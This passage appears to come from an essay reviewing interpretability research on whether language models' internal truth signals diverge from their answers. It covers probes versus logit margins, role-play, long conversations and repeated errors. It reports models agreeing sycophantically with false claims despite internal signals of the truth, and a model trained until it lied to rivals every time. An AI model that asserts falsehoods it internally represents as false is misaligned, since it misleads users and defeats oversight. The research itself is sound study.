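But the logit margin, here the score for YES minus the score for NO, also separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, and it can be read without training a probe. The model tended to give valid conclusions higher margins, but it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, and every margin was above zero, so it always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations too high.

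An invented example shows how a good ranking can produce uniform answers. Suppose the premises are that every bus on route 9 is electric and that bus 41 is on route 9, and the model gives six possible conclusions these margins:

| Conclusion | Follows? | Margin (invented) | Answer with cut-off at 0 | Answer with cut-off at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus 41 is electric | yes | 4.0 | YES | YES |
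| At least one bus on route 9 is electric | yes | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Every electric bus is on route 9 | no | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| A bus that isn't electric isn't on route 9 | yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| Bus 41 is the only bus on route 9 | no | 2.4 | YES | NO |
| Bus 41 is not electric | no | 2.0 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the cut-off at zero, the model still gets only three of the six conclusions right, but with the cut-off at 2.9, it gets five right. No cut-off can get all six right, because one invalid conclusion has a higher margin than one of the valid ones.

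Villuri and colleagues applied the same fix to the real model. They fitted a single cut-off, which also came out at about 2.9, and tested it on structures left out of the fitting. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the cut-off worked just as well, and requires knowing only that half the conclusions are valid.

Comparing the probe with the model's raw answers is therefore unfair, because fitting a probe includes fitting the constant b, which sets a suitable cut-off, while the model's own cut-off stays at zero. The probe was 90% accurate on these items, 40 percentage points better than the raw answers but only 9 points better than the margin with a fitted cut-off.

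Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as moving the cut-off. The average margin fell to nearly zero and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the items stayed broadly similar. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing and answer labels, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and the quality of the ranking varied much less than accuracy did.

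In larger models from the same family, the threshold was no longer a problem:

| | 0.6 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin with a fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model's written answers were less accurate than the middle model's because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to 0.008. A probe correctly classified 63% of the 82 items that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

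*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar case in forecasting. A probe and the model's stated confidence were equally good at ranking forecasts by whether they would prove correct, with AUCs of 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's probabilities matched the actual success rates more closely. On questions from one unfamiliar news source, the AUC for stated confidence fell to 0.587, so its ranking was not always reliable.

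### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare the probe with the margin to find out why. They distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Probe AUC | Margin AUC | What could recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a better cut-off |
| Concealed | high | near 0.5 | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | low | low | nothing, since there is no verdict to recover |

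The comparison is useful only if it sometimes shows that there is nothing to recover. In a test of this, Qwen3-0.6B read about an ant that starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up, then had to say whether the ant ends at a given position. Each false position was the true end of another ant's path, so a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.5. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so there was almost nothing to recover. For paths of two or three moves, which the model could partly follow, the margin had an AUC of 0.59 and the probe 0.70.

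A persistent seeming would need at least some concealment. In a purely miscalibrated model, nothing favours NO, because an invalid conclusion only gets a weaker YES than a valid one. Bealer's case is different because the set axiom seems true to him while he denies it. Complete concealment would not match his case either, because a seeming pulls a person towards assent, and a signal with a similar pull would leave some trace in the margin. The closest match would be a model whose margin does better than chance but much worse than the probe. In the logic task the margin did nearly as well as the probe, and in the ant task both were weak.

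Whether a probe finds a representation depends on the labels it is trained to predict. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at classifying the pieces as black or white, but 99% accurate at classifying them as "mine" or "yours". A researcher who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the model did not clearly represent the board.

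The threshold account also fails when the ranking is reversed. Villuri and colleagues tried arbitrary answer labels, with B for a conclusion that followed and A for one that did not. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, so it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. The output still separated the two kinds of conclusion, but the model matched them to the wrong letters.

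Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversed rankings with ordinary labels. He asked models whether a human or an AI wrote German texts. On newspaper extracts, the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B leaned towards "AI" more strongly for the human texts than for the AI ones, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.24. Probes on such extracts typically reached about 0.97. A preference for one answer cannot reverse the ranking, because it raises or lowers every score alike.

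But this does not establish that the models had recognised the authors and concealed it, because classifiers that counted words did as well as the probes, or better. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper extracts to short chat messages, most of them ranked the messages the wrong way round. The hidden states seem to have encoded features of style that were associated with different authors in different kinds of text, but not authorship in general.

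His results for negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", are better evidence of concealment. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several models failed to use this information in their answers until they had post-training. In those models, at least, a bad threshold was not the main problem.

### Why decoding is not use

Hidden states contain a lot of information that has no bearing on the answer. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed models pictures of coloured shapes and asked questions such as whether there was a blue sphere. Probes could also recover the colours of objects the questions didn't mention. It would be odd to say that a model was withholding the colour of a cylinder when it correctly answered "yes" about the sphere. To find out whether a model uses some information,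 researchers have to change that information and see what happens to the answer, as Pandey did by ablating attention heads.

A powerful enough probe can also compute an answer that the model never reached. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested for this with 800 three-digit addition problems, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong. They trained probes on the model's hidden state at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the correct sum. In the last few layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time, so they must often have predicted the right digit when the model wrote a wrong one.

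Sun and colleagues asked whether the probes were reading the sum from the model or calculating it themselves. A probe that could add should predict the sum wherever it can read the two numbers. At layer 5, probes recovered the digits of both numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but they could predict the sum well only in much later layers, so they were not doing the whole calculation. A very simple probe, which reads the digit as an angle on a circle, did about as well as a small neural network, which also counts against the idea that the probes did most of the calculation.

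The probes might still have done the last step of the addition themselves. In 358 + 467, the hundreds digits add up to 7, and a carried 1 makes the first digit 8. Suppose the hidden state contains the 7 and the carried 1 separately, but the model fails to combine them and writes 725. A probe trained on correct sums could learn to combine them and report 8, even though the model never represented 8 as the first digit. Sun and colleagues prefer a cautious interpretation, on which the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result, which would not amount to the model withholding a correct answer.

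Visible features of the text can also mislead a researcher. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write conclusions instead of judging them, then compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the written answer, such as its length and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the classifier predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.95, and the probes with 0.82. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so a reader could spot many errors without looking inside the model.

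The correctness labels can also be misleading. An automatic method that looked for shared keywords marked 15.7% of the written conclusions as correct, but two stronger AI models applying a strict standard accepted only 5.5%. The keyword labels depended partly on how the answer looked, so a probe that had learned to detect only an answer's appearance would seem to detect its correctness, even on new topics.

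Even the YES-or-NO logic task contained such cues. With the premises removed, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.82, presumably because many invalid ones sounded implausible. Sentences that kept the same words but swapped who did what to whom provide better evidence. For those, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them, so the model must have processed the argument to some extent.

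### What a correctness probe may have learned

A probe that passes all these checks and still separates right answers from wrong ones may be measuring how strongly the model favours each answer, not whether the answer is right. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) defend this interpretation in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*. They define an answer's basin as all the texts with which a model could give that answer, and its mass as the total probability of those texts. If a model writes "Canberra" with probability 0.5 and "It's Canberra" with probability 0.2, and no other text gives that answer, the answer's mass is 0.7.

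Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. After a model has read or written an answer, its hidden state reflects the answer's mass, along a direction that is similar from one question to the next.
2. Capable models usually give more mass to right answers than to wrong ones, so in an ordinary training set the labels "right" and "wrong" largely coincide with high and low mass.
3. A probe trained on those labels could therefore succeed by learning mass.
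4. If it has learned correctness, it should still pick right answers after training on questions where the right answer has less mass. If it has learned mass, that training should reverse it.
5. The training does reverse it, so the probe's direction reflects mass.

To test the fourth step, Yu and colleagues trained one probe on pairs of answers where the model strongly favoured the right answer, and another on pairs where it strongly favoured the wrong one. They always labelled the right answer as right. They tested both probes on the same new questions and compared them with a baseline, a simple score based on the probability of each answer's text. In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the first probe chose right answers more often than the baseline and the second chose them less often.

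A further experiment trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which of the two had more mass. On new science questions, such a probe on Qwen2.5-7B chose the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for the baseline. Since its training included no right answers, it presumably succeeded because the model tends to give right answers more mass.

The reversal shows that mass can dominate what a probe learns, but not that models have no separate representation of truth. A model that strongly favours a wrong answer may not know the right one, in which case its hidden states contain no truth signal for a probe to learn. Sycophancy experiments that keep only questions the model answers correctly under neutral conditions avoid this problem.

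If the hypothesis is right about truth probes generally, it changes what could explain a dissociation between a probe and the model's answer. When a user's claim makes the model favour Sydney over Canberra, a probe that measures probability mass in the same context should also favour Sydney. If the probe still favours Canberra, it must be measuring something else.

### Right answers that the model hardly ever gives

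In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) report the best evidence that a probe can read more than the model's preferences. They asked three models roughly 1,700 factual questions and collected up to 1,000 different answers to each. They then paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. This measures ranking within a question, so moving a threshold cannot change it.

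They compared a linear probe with scores from the model's own output probabilities. The probe ranked answers better for every model and every type of question, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but only 14% for Llama-3-8B. In one example, they asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name it could confuse with a BMW engine called the B58:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of judging it true | Probe score |
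|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *Pairs in the right order* | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked it first. Something similar happened in 9% of the questions, where the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once. This is hard to explain if the probe measures only how likely the model is to give an answer. (The probe has a threshold problem of its own, however. With a cut-off at 0.5, it would reject all six answers.)

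Training explains part of the gap, perhaps much of it. The probe learned from about 2,000 other questions with known answers, whereas the output scores involved no training. Liu and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, after which its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of their three question sets. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, letting the probe choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

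Their example is also not a dissociation in the sense defined earlier. The probe read Gemma's hidden state after the researchers had added "Volvo Buses" to the text, but that answer was not in the text when Gemma wrote "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A person in that state recognises the word when she hears it, but until then she has nothing in mind to reject, whereas a person with a persistent seeming is already considering the proposition.

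*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to showing a dissociation, because it reads the hidden states at the words that give the model's answer. When Mistral-7B-Instruct answered general-knowledge questions wrongly, its hidden state at the answer often indicated the error. A probe on these states detected wrong answers with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output scores.

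Orgad and colleagues also generated 30 answers to each question and let the probe choose one. The gain in accuracy was small when the model was already mostly right, but it reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions, including some where the model usually repeated the same wrong answer and only occasionally gave the right one. The model's usual answer was bound to do badly in those groups because they were defined by its being wrong, but a probe with no information would have done badly too.

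Their other results limit how much this supports a general truth signal. When they tested probes on a different kind of task, the probes rarely did better than the output scores alone. A misplaced threshold still doesn't explain everything, but the hidden states may carry several signals, each useful for one kind of question, rather than a single signal for truth.

### A threshold test for sycophancy

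There are reasons to doubt that the fault Villuri and colleagues found in their logic task also explains sycophancy. No user insists on a false claim in that task. Their smallest model already leaned heavily towards YES before post-training, so this bias did not come from training it to please people. The fault had also disappeared by 4 billion parameters, whereas Pandey found sycophancy in a model with 70 billion.

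However, one of Pandey's results looks very similar. Qwen3-8B agreed with every false claim, although a probe could still distinguish false statements from true ones. The model's margins could have been lower for false claims than for true ones and still all have favoured agreement. A threshold measured on another task can't settle whether this happened. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), 18 of 21 models said "Yes" too seldom in a test of when models choose to act, and a model's threshold there did not consistently predict its threshold elsewhere.

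A direct test would start with equal numbers of true and false claims, all of which the model judges correctly when nobody has expressed an opinion. Each claim would appear once in a neutral prompt and once with a user endorsing it. The experimenter would record the margin in favour of agreeing and use a probe trained only on neutral prompts to read the hidden states in both contexts.

If sycophancy is a threshold effect, the endorsement should raise the margin by about the same amount for true and false claims. Suppose that without an endorsement, a true claim has a margin of 2 and a false one has a margin of −2. An endorsement that adds 3 points raises them to 5 and 1. The model now agrees with both, but a cut-off at 3 would restore the right answers. The truth signal would still lower the false claim's margin, and anyone with access to the output scores could see this. If the endorsement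 instead adds 2 points to the true claim and 6 to the false one, both margins become 4 and no cut-off can separate them.

| Margin AUC after the endorsement | Probe AUC after the endorsement | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| stays high | stays high | the threshold has shifted |
| falls | stays high | the output no longer reflects the signal, so the signal is at least partly concealed |
| falls | falls | the endorsement has changed the signal itself |

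To confirm a threshold shift, the experimenter would fit one cut-off on some of the endorsed claims and check that it restores accuracy on the rest.

Rates of agreement are not enough for this test. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' steering experiment, agreement with false claims changed much more than agreement with true ones. A uniform shift in the margins could produce the same pattern if the margins for true claims were already far above the cut-off.

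The experimenter should also have half the users ask "Am I right?" and the other half ask "Am I wrong?". *Sensitivity or Criterion?* points out that a measured threshold reflects every bias in the response, including a preference for one answer word. A model that favoured the word YES would agree with the users who asked if they were right and contradict the ones who asked if they were wrong.

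## Whether the truth signal stays fixed while the model says the opposite

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after a viewer has measured them and found them equal. A truth signal that resembles this seeming should also stay fixed when the model starts to assert the opposite. If the signal changes with the assertion, the model is more like a viewer who starts to see the lines as equal, and there is no longer a conflict to compare with the illusion.

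A researcher can test whether the signal stays fixed by measuring it for one statement in a neutral context and again in a context where the model asserts the opposite. Raw scores can mislead, because a change of format, such as an added instruction, may raise or lower the scores of all statements. Suppose that in the neutral context false statements average −3, true ones average 3, and the claim about Sydney scores −3. In the second context, false statements average −5 and true ones average 1. If the claim now scores −5, its position relative to the two averages hasn't changed. If it still scores −3, it has moved a third of the way from the false average to the true one.

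### Models that play people from the past

Physicists in Charles Darwin's day believed that light waves travelled through a luminiferous aether, and a language model playing Darwin may say so too. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether playing such a role changes the model's truth signal or only what it says. Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and 15 characters, of whom ten were historical figures such as Marie Curie and Thucydides and five were types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they used 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

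Three methods put the model into character. The lightest was a prompt describing the person and the period. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. Character training went further. It first taught the model to follow a short written account of the character's outlook, then trained it on self-descriptions in character. The comparison models had emergent misalignment, a broad tendency towards harmful views that can result from narrow training, in this case on bad medical advice.

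To compare models, they put the probe's readings on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

On this scale, 0 is the model's false region and 1 is its true region. The researchers tested how firmly a model held to a false claim by writing the claim into the model's own turn and replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

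| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Movement towards the true region | Claims defended when challenged | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning barely changed the truth signal. The characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 afterwards, so they must have scored about 0.38 before, presumably because outdated science is more plausible than a typical falsehood. Truths from the same periods scored 0.86. When challenged, the models gave up most of the false claims, often while staying in character, but defended 64.9% of the true ones.

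Character training is more interesting for the comparison with seemings, because the model stood by most of its false claims while the signal moved only part of the way. The 0.124 isn't quite comparable with the other two figures, because it measures how much further the character's own falsehoods moved at layer 30 than falsehoods the character would have rejected. At layer 56 this difference was 0.201.

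The harmful falsehoods whose truth signal moved by 0.28 denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. But the misaligned models also often defended harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany, and the signal for those had hardly moved. So a model can defend a false claim even when its truth signal for that claim hardly moves.

The raw scores complicate this picture. When the model took on a character, its scores fell for every kind of statement, but they fell least for the character's own falsehoods. These are the changes at layer 30:

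| Kind of statement | Prompt only | Persona fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Simple truths from any period | −2.38 | −2.55 |
| Truths the character would accept | −1.61 | −1.00 |
| Falsehoods the character would reject | −1.88 | −1.67 |
| Falsehoods the character would believe | −0.91 | −0.07 |

After fine-tuning, the gap between truths the character would accept and falsehoods the character would believe had shrunk by 0.93. When the model plays Darwin, the probe's scores for Darwin's mistakes are therefore somewhat closer to its scores for truths, even though the mistakes' scores do not rise. Sturgeon and colleagues call this effect protection. It also appeared at layer 56, where the character's own falsehoods lost 0.86 points less than the rejected ones after a prompt and 0.93 less after fine-tuning, with a positive difference for all 15 characters.

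The figures from layer 56 are the better evidence. The probe was trained on plain sentences, and when Sturgeon and colleagues tested it on sentences in chat format, it separated true from false no better than chance around layer 30 but had an AUC of 0.92 at layer 56. Some of the protection may also come from the historical setting in general, because in one test on Llama, biographical facts about the wrong characters produced about three quarters of the effect of facts about the right one.

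### Conversations that reverse the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much less insulation in Gemma 3 27B. They used yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and completed each one with "Yes" and then with "No". A classifier φ, trained on general questions, scored the hidden state at the answer word. They then added up, over all questions q,

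margin = sum of [φ(q, right answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)].

A positive margin means that the right answers look truer to the classifier overall, and a negative one means that the wrong answers do.

In their first test, the user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer. After this instruction and two examples, the margin for general science questions turned negative. The model's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as one would expect if it was playing along. Taken at face value, the negative margin would mean that a game is enough to reverse the truth signal.

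Lampinen and colleagues suspected instead that the classifier had learned which answer was appropriate. In ordinary conversation the appropriate answer is the true one, so a classifier trained only on ordinary questions could learn to detect either truth or appropriateness. They therefore added opposite-day questions to the training set, still labelled by their factually correct answers, and used the resulting direction in their later experiments.

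Even this direction did not stay fixed in longer conversations. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually called itself a god. By the end of each conversation the margin for questions on its topic had become negative, while the margin for general facts stayed positive. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

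| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

(The right answers about consciousness are debatable, which is one reason for including the chakras.)

In the chakra conversation, the model switched to answering every chakra question wrongly, and the truth signal shifted with it to favour the wrong answers. There was therefore no general dissociation between the two.

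Lampinen and colleagues think the signal adapts to the role the model is playing at that moment, so it could change without the model changing its mind. In another test, the conversation was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The signal switched back and forth with the speaker, which would be odd if it tracked sincere opinions. Stories changed the signal far less than the conversations did. It hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after one about a language model becoming conscious. If false content alone were responsible, the stories should have had a stronger effect.

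The researchers had produced the reversal by replaying existing text as if Gemma had written it, and a similar conversation with Gemma itself gave similar results. When they added a turn in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin moved back towards the right answers but remained below zero.

The smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Small models may make less use of a long conversation, so this does not necessarily mean that their truth signal is better protected from it. Still, the result suggests that making a model larger will not automatically protect its truth signal.

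### Errors that the model repeats

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed the truth signal for a model's own answers from one turn to the next. A probe learned to distinguish right from wrong first answers to quiz questions, using the average hidden state over the words of the answer. Tran then froze the probe and applied it to the model's second answer, after the user had asked again, agreed, proposed a wrong answer or supplied the right one. These are average changes in the probe's score, between 0 and 1, for Qwen2.5-7B:

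| First answer | User's next message | Second answer | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | asks again | still wrong | +0.38 |
| wrong | supplies the right answer | right | +0.64 |
| right | proposes a wrong answer | wrong | −0.35 |

The last two rows are what one would expect of a truth signal, which should score a right answer higher than a wrong one. The first row is surprising because the probe's score for a wrong answer rose after the model gave that answer again, on 79 of 80 distinct questions. The rise was about as large when the second answer repeated the first word for word. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks the answer the model keeps rather than the truth.

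If so, the signal does not stay fixed, because repeating a false answer moves the signal closer to it. After the user had proposed a wrong answer, the probe's AUC on questions outside its training set fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The frozen probe might score any repeated answer higher, but a uniform rise would not explain this drop, because it would leave the ranking of answers unchanged.

Tran also had the model judge whether its own answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "true". The AUC of this measure was 0.85 before the user proposed a wrong answer and 0.86 afterwards. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, the probability fell by 0.85 on average. So Qwen2.5-7B could still recognise many of the errors it had just adopted, even though the frozen probe had become poor at detecting them.

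The rise on repeated errors may not be general. It appeared in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when Tran tested the probes on the questions used to train them. But a probe can memorise that a particular first answer is wrong and score it close to 0, so almost any change in the hidden state will raise the score. On questions outside the training set, the average rise in Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.32. The result in Llama-3-8B gave some support, with a rise of 0.20 after Tran cut off text that the model had wrongly added to its answers. The pattern did not hold in the four other models in this check, and in Mistral-7B and Phi-4 the scores of repeated errors fell. The finding was also exploratory, since neither of the two hypotheses Tran had registered in advance was confirmed.

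### How the training of the probe affects insulation

A probe's insulation from the model's false answers can come partly from how the probe was trained. Lampinen and colleagues had to train on opposite-day prompts to find a direction that kept tracking the truth during the game. The result still reflects something in the model, because training could not have found such a direction unless the hidden states still distinguished true answers from false ones. But another direction, which had worked equally well in ordinary conversation, reversed during the game.

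Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolated the problem with a simpler game. A message gives the model a secret bit, either 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| Who asks | Secret bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the required answer are always equal in trials with allies, so a probe trained only on those trials may learn either one and still be perfect on new trials with allies. On trials with rivals, its AUC should be 1 if it has learned the bit and 0 if it has learned the required answer.

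Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained only on allies had an average AUC of 0.006 on rivals, while a probe trained on both had an AUC of 1.000 on the same rival hidden states. Whether a researcher concludes that the truth signal seems to have flipped to match the lie or stayed perfectly fixed might therefore depend on which probe they use.

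Retraining a probe for each condition can have a similar effect. Jayabahu varied the wording of the instruction telling Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. Under one wording, a probe retrained on the ally trials had an AUC of 0.080 on rival trials, while a probe trained on a different wording and then frozen had an AUC of 0.986. Both probes were perfectly accurate on ally trials.

These figures come from an artificial task in which the prompt states the secret bit. The successful probe may just read a stored copy of that bit, which is much easier than recovering a fact the model learned in training. The probe trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as many examples. Still, Jayabahu gives a good reason not to conclude that the truth has disappeared from the hidden states when the signal reverses.

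This limits what the chakra result can show. The truth signal on this topic reversed whether or not the classifier was trained on opposite-day prompts, so training on those prompts did not cause the reversal. But the classifier was not trained on conversations like the one about chakras. If it had been, it might have found a direction that stayed fixed there too.

The opposite danger is that a researcher with enough labelled contexts can search for whatever stays constant across them and call it the truth signal. Nobody identifies how the Müller-Lyer lines look by searching for whatever stays the same when the viewer changes her mind. To test insulation fairly, researchers should therefore choose the probe first, then try it in contexts unlike those it was trained on.

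Fixing the probe in advance can make it less accurate when the experiment changes the model's weights, because further training can rotate the direction that separates true from false. In Sturgeon and colleagues' study, the measured extra movement of the character's own falsehoods after character training depended heavily on the probe. At layer 56 it was 0.04 with the original probe, 0.20 with a retrained one, and 0.39 with the original direction and newly measured averages for true and false statements. All three figures are positive, so the signal moved in the character's favour, but how far it moved is uncertain. For the denial of atrocities, though, the original probe showed more movement than the retrained one (0.48 against 0.29).

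In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the probe. They used statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk in a country called Jamoates, which are neither true nor false of the real world. They first trained a probe to count these statements as not true, then retrained it to count them as true and checked which real truths it no longer accepted. Across sixteen models, the retrained probes rejected up to 32.7% of the truths they had previously accepted. They rejected fewer when the statements came from familiar fiction, such as Bikini Bottom being in the Pacific Ocean.

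The hidden states of the real truths were the same throughout the probe experiment, and only the boundary between "true" and "not true" moved, although the experiment is sometimes called a test of stable belief. The result shows that some truths lie close to unfamiliar invented statements in the model's hidden states, so a small change in the labels can put them on the wrong side of the boundary. In a separate test of the models' answers, Dies and colleagues put 100 of the invented statements into the prompt, and a model stopped accepting up to 36.3% of the truths it had previously accepted. Unlike the probe experiment, this test changed the context, and it suggests that unfamiliar material can change a model's answers about unrelated facts.

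### Why the studies reach different results

The three main studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | Tran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the claim | the user's turn | the model's reply to a question | the model's reply to a question |
| Hidden state | last token of the statement | the word "Yes" or "No" | average over the answer |
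| Probe's training | plain true and false statements | general questions, with and without opposite day | the model's first answers |
| Main model | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5-7B |

The position of the claim might explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their analysis with the statement in the model's turn, and the results did not change significantly. Position could matter because the model can represent a statement in the user's turn as false without having affirmed or denied it. At the word "Yes" in the model's own turn, the hidden state may also represent whether that answer suits the conversation so far, so a signal read there would follow the role more closely.

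Model size doesn't explain the difference either. Among the Gemma 3 models, the larger ones had less stable signals, but the model in the persona study was larger than all of them and its signal was fairly stable. The models come from different developers, and nobody has run both experiments on the same model.

Probe results also vary with the choice of direction and layer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis from Ying and colleagues that some truth directions are general while others are specific to one domain. If so, two probes could disagree about the same hidden state because they had learned different directions. *How Context Shapes Truth*, by Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, compares truth directions for statements with and without added context in four models. The directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and closer together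 in middle layers, so a probe trained without context should transfer badly to statements with context if it is used at an early layer.

The most important difference between the two studies is probably what the context contained. A prompt that makes the model play Darwin describes his identity, his period and the limits of his knowledge, but it need not mention the aether. The chakra conversation was about chakras, and the questions were based on strange claims the model had already made. The signal did not reverse for general facts, which the conversation had not discussed. If this explanation is right, the two studies hardly conflict, because a role has little effect on claims that nobody has discussed, while a conversation in which the model argues for a claim can reverse the signal for that claim.

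Other work also suggests that assertions in the context matter. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) had already described truth directions as sensitive to context. Sarkar, Ramu and Rudinger (2026) had two models cooperate in a dialogue and, as Tran reports, found that one model's assertion could shift the other's internal representation of whether a proposition was true. The second model did not have to make the assertion itself, so role-playing cannot be the whole explanation. It may have treated its partner's assertion as evidence, as a person normally would.

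The timing of a reading can matter too. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposite preferences and had them discuss a choice for ten rounds. Their classifier tracked whether the copies agreed, and the choices were matters of opinion, so this was not a truth signal. When a model changed its position, its stated choice changed before the internal signal fully reflected the change. If truth signals have a similar delay, a researcher who reads one immediately after a model changes its answer could wrongly conclude that the signal stays fixed. By comparison, in the line-length illusion, the lines still look unequal an hour after someone measures them.

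The agreement signal was also very noisy within single conversations. On average, it reversed direction at more than half of the turns, although the models' stated choices changed much less often. Simhi and colleagues found a clear pattern only when they averaged over many conversations. One reading that disagrees with a model's answer is therefore weak evidence of a lasting conflict, and one reversal is weak evidence of a lasting change in the signal.

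An experiment with one model could separate these explanations. The model would play Darwin and argue for the aether over several turns, while saying nothing about his other outdated beliefs. The researcher would fix the probe beforehand and apply it throughout to claims about the aether and to the undiscussed beliefs, in both the user's turns and the model's. If discussion moves the signal, the aether claims should drift towards the true region while the undiscussed errors stay roughly where the role first put them. If the role itself is responsible, both should move together.

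## Whether the model rejects what it represents, and whether the lasting state can be the false one

In the Müller-Lyer illusion the state that lasts is false, but in a sycophantic model it is true:

| | State that lasts | What conflicts with it | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller-Lyer lines | the lines look unequal (false) | the belief that they are equal (true) | a ruler |
| Sycophantic answer | a signal that Sydney isn't the capital (true) | the answer that it is (false) | a user's remark |

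This reversal alone does not undermine the comparison. Suppose two plain lines are equal and look equal, but a viewer measures them with a warped ruler and concludes that one is longer. The lines will probably still look equal to her. Her seeming is true and her belief is false, but she rejected the appearance for a reason, as the viewer of the illusion did.

The reversal matters more as evidence. The viewer with the warped ruler had a reason for the false belief, though a bad one, but a user's remark may give the model no reason at all for its false answer. If so, the model has rejected nothing and has only said something false. A true signal is also easy to explain as knowledge that the model fails to express. That explanation would not work for a model that stated the truth while a signal for the false answer remained, because nobody can know a falsehood.

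### Whether an objection is a reason

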